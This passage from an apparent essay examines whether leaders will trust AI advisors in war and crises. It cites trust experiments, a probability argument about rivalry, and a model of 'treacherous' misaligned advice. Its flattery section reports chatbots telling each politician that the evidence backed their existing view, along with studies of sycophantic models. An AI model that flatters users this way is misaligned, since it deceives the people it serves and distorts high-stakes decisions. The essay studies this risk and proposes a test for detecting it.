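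The cadets switched more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Training may explain these results, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. In the easier rounds, anyone could check the AI's answer against a guide, so the experiment provides little evidence about opaque advice.

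Experienced soldiers seem warier of AI when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports an experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close copy of a real system for choosing targets. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign that participants deferred to the AI too readily.

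These results fit the premise that people discount a machine's advice when the stakes are high and reasons are missing. They do not show that people were mistaken to do so, because the experiment measured approval and some of those strikes may have been wrong. Soldiers could also behave differently in war. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the soldiers would have acted differently if nobody had been studying them. The commenter cited reports from Gaza that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong, and that commanders had set the level of confidence they would accept.

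*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about how much they would trust an imaginary new AI technology in a large war, varying nine of its features at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 when the AI was as precise as possible and 0.59 when it was moderately precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. An AI that can only recommend would have an advantage on control, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

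### Flattery

A leader may follow an advisor closely because it recommends what the leader already wanted. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries' intentions, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

AlgorithmWatch tested this with two emails of the kind an official might receive. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong regulation of AI, and the other from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about its costs. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence. Each answer would have supported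 the politician's existing view. The chatbot had been instructed to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, and its conclusion did not reverse in every test.

People seem to like AI models that agree with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. But Park and colleagues found that people often chose to consult an advisor that shared their values and reached the opposite conclusion, so at least some users want to hear disagreement.

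Flattery can lead a leader to follow more of an advisor's recommendations while gaining less from them. The leader in the example of ten recommendations followed 76% of them and gained 15.2 of the 48 points available. If a flattering advisor had replaced the two counterintuitive recommendations with whatever the leader already preferred, the leader might have followed all ten but would have gained only the 8 points from the unsurprising ones.

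Flattery also makes leaders too sure of themselves. Suppose a leader is 60% confident in a plan and consults an advisor that is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the advisor judges independently and agrees, the leader's confidence should rise to 86%. If the advisor would agree with whatever the leader thinks, its agreement is not evidence, and the leader's confidence should stay at 60%. A leader who cannot tell these cases apart may stop looking for other opinions.

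Egorov and Sonin find in their model that people who underestimate an AI's incentive to please mistake its accommodation of their politics for information, and that better-informed people receive less slanted advice. The model also suggests a test: vary a user's stated preferences and beliefs independently and see how the answers change. The prime minister's staff could put the same facts to the advisor as if from a hawk who expected war, a hawk who expected peace, and doves of each kind. If the advice changed with the preferences, they would know that the advisor was trying to please.

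The recommendation to withdraw the brigades is unlikely to be flattery, because the prime minister and every senior official dislike it. This counts slightly in its favour, though it would count for less if the prime minister had often talked to the advisor about being remembered as a peacemaker.

### The rivalry argument

Fear of rivals might overcome leaders' distrust even if nothing else did. Hill and Blair, writing in War on the Rocks, treat AI-enabled decision-making as inevitable. The argument that rivalry will force leaders to accept it has three steps:

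1. Leaders who follow good advice win more often than those who refuse it.
2. Other leaders copy the winners, or lose power to people who do.
3. Leaders who fear a rival's advisor follow their own on weaker evidence.

If all of this is true, distrust should fade as competition weeds out the governments that refuse good advice.

The first step is plausible, but leaders may have trouble confirming it. If following the advisor raised a government's chance of success in a crisis from 50% to 60%, leaders would need to observe about 390 crises with the advice and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a rise from 50% to 90% would take about 20 of each. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* points out that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse. Football coaches had thousands of examples a season and still took about forty years to adopt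 better tactics.

Leaders do not always wait for so much evidence. The Prussian General Staff, a body of professional planners, had existed for half a century when Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866. One general who received an order from its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, is said to have asked who General Moltke was. Prussia won within seven weeks and then defeated France in 1870–71. These victories, rather than the staff's earlier work, persuaded most of the great powers to set up general staffs of their own over the following decades, many on the Prussian model.

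The same history shows how a government can suffer for trusting its experts. On 1 August 1914 Emperor Wilhelm II briefly believed that France would stay neutral, and he told the staff to send the whole army east against Russia. The staff's chief, Moltke's nephew, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Wilhelm had no way to check this, and a former head of the staff's railway division later argued that it was wrong. It soon became clear that France would not stay neutral, and Germany attacked it through Belgium as the staff had planned. The attack brought Britain into a war that Germany lost. By then other countries had been copying the German staff for decades.

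An early disaster could also stop other leaders from copying. Suppose five governments each follow an advisor on two decisions as dangerous as the withdrawal, the advisors are right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the country. The chance that at least one of the ten decisions ruins a country is then 40%. Other leaders might then abandon their advisors, as many participants in Dietvorst's experiments rejected a model after seeing it make mistakes. If all ten decisions succeeded, other leaders might copy too eagerly, since ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

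Competition could still favour followers in the long run. Suppose 100 governments follow such advisors, and each good decision makes a country 10% more powerful while each bad one destroys it. After 20 decisions, about 36 countries would survive, each almost seven times as powerful as at the start. A country that had refused all advice and grown no more powerful would be too weak to resist them. Followers would dominate the world even though following had destroyed nearly two-thirds of the countries that tried it. Their dominance would not prove that following had been a good bet for any one country.

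### Fear and the standard of proof

The third step does not require anyone to have won yet, because a leader may act on fear alone. With a gain of 1 point from sound advice and a loss of 20 (the country's independence) from treacherous advice, the limit on m, the chance that the advisor is misaligned, was 4.8%. That assumed that deciding alone was safe. Suppose instead that a rival guided by its own advisor has a chance q of conquering a country whose leader decides alone, and that sound advice would prevent this. Refusing now costs 20 × q on average, so the limit becomes

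m < (1 + 20q) / 21

| Chance of conquest if the leader decides alone | Follow only if m is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 52% |

The alarming recommendation had raised the prime minister's estimate of m, the chance of conquest, from 2% to about 17%. A 13% chance would be enough to make following the recommendation the better choice. The advice is no better than before and just as likely to be treacherous, and the prime minister follows it only because refusing has become more dangerous.

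The rival's leader may also distrust AI, which makes the threat smaller. If following its AI advisor would give the rival a 50% chance of conquest, but it would follow the advice only 20% of the time, the chance of conquest is 10%. The limit is then 14%, and the prime minister should still refuse. But governments can rarely see whether a rival is obeying its advisor. They may attribute any clever move to an AI, and a rival has reason to encourage that belief. Two leaders who distrust their advisors could both end up obeying them because each fears the other already does.

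Lushenko's survey offers some evidence against this step. The officers trusted the imaginary technology about equally whether an ally or an adversary had also adopted it. Some felt less confident when China had it, because China might have developed countermeasures. But the survey measured trust, and a commander may use a system without trusting it if the alternative seems worse.

Armies' conduct suggests that they accept weaker proof under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000.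 In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process finds a hundred targets a year, while an AI could find fifty a day. Rivals can easily see and copy gains like these.
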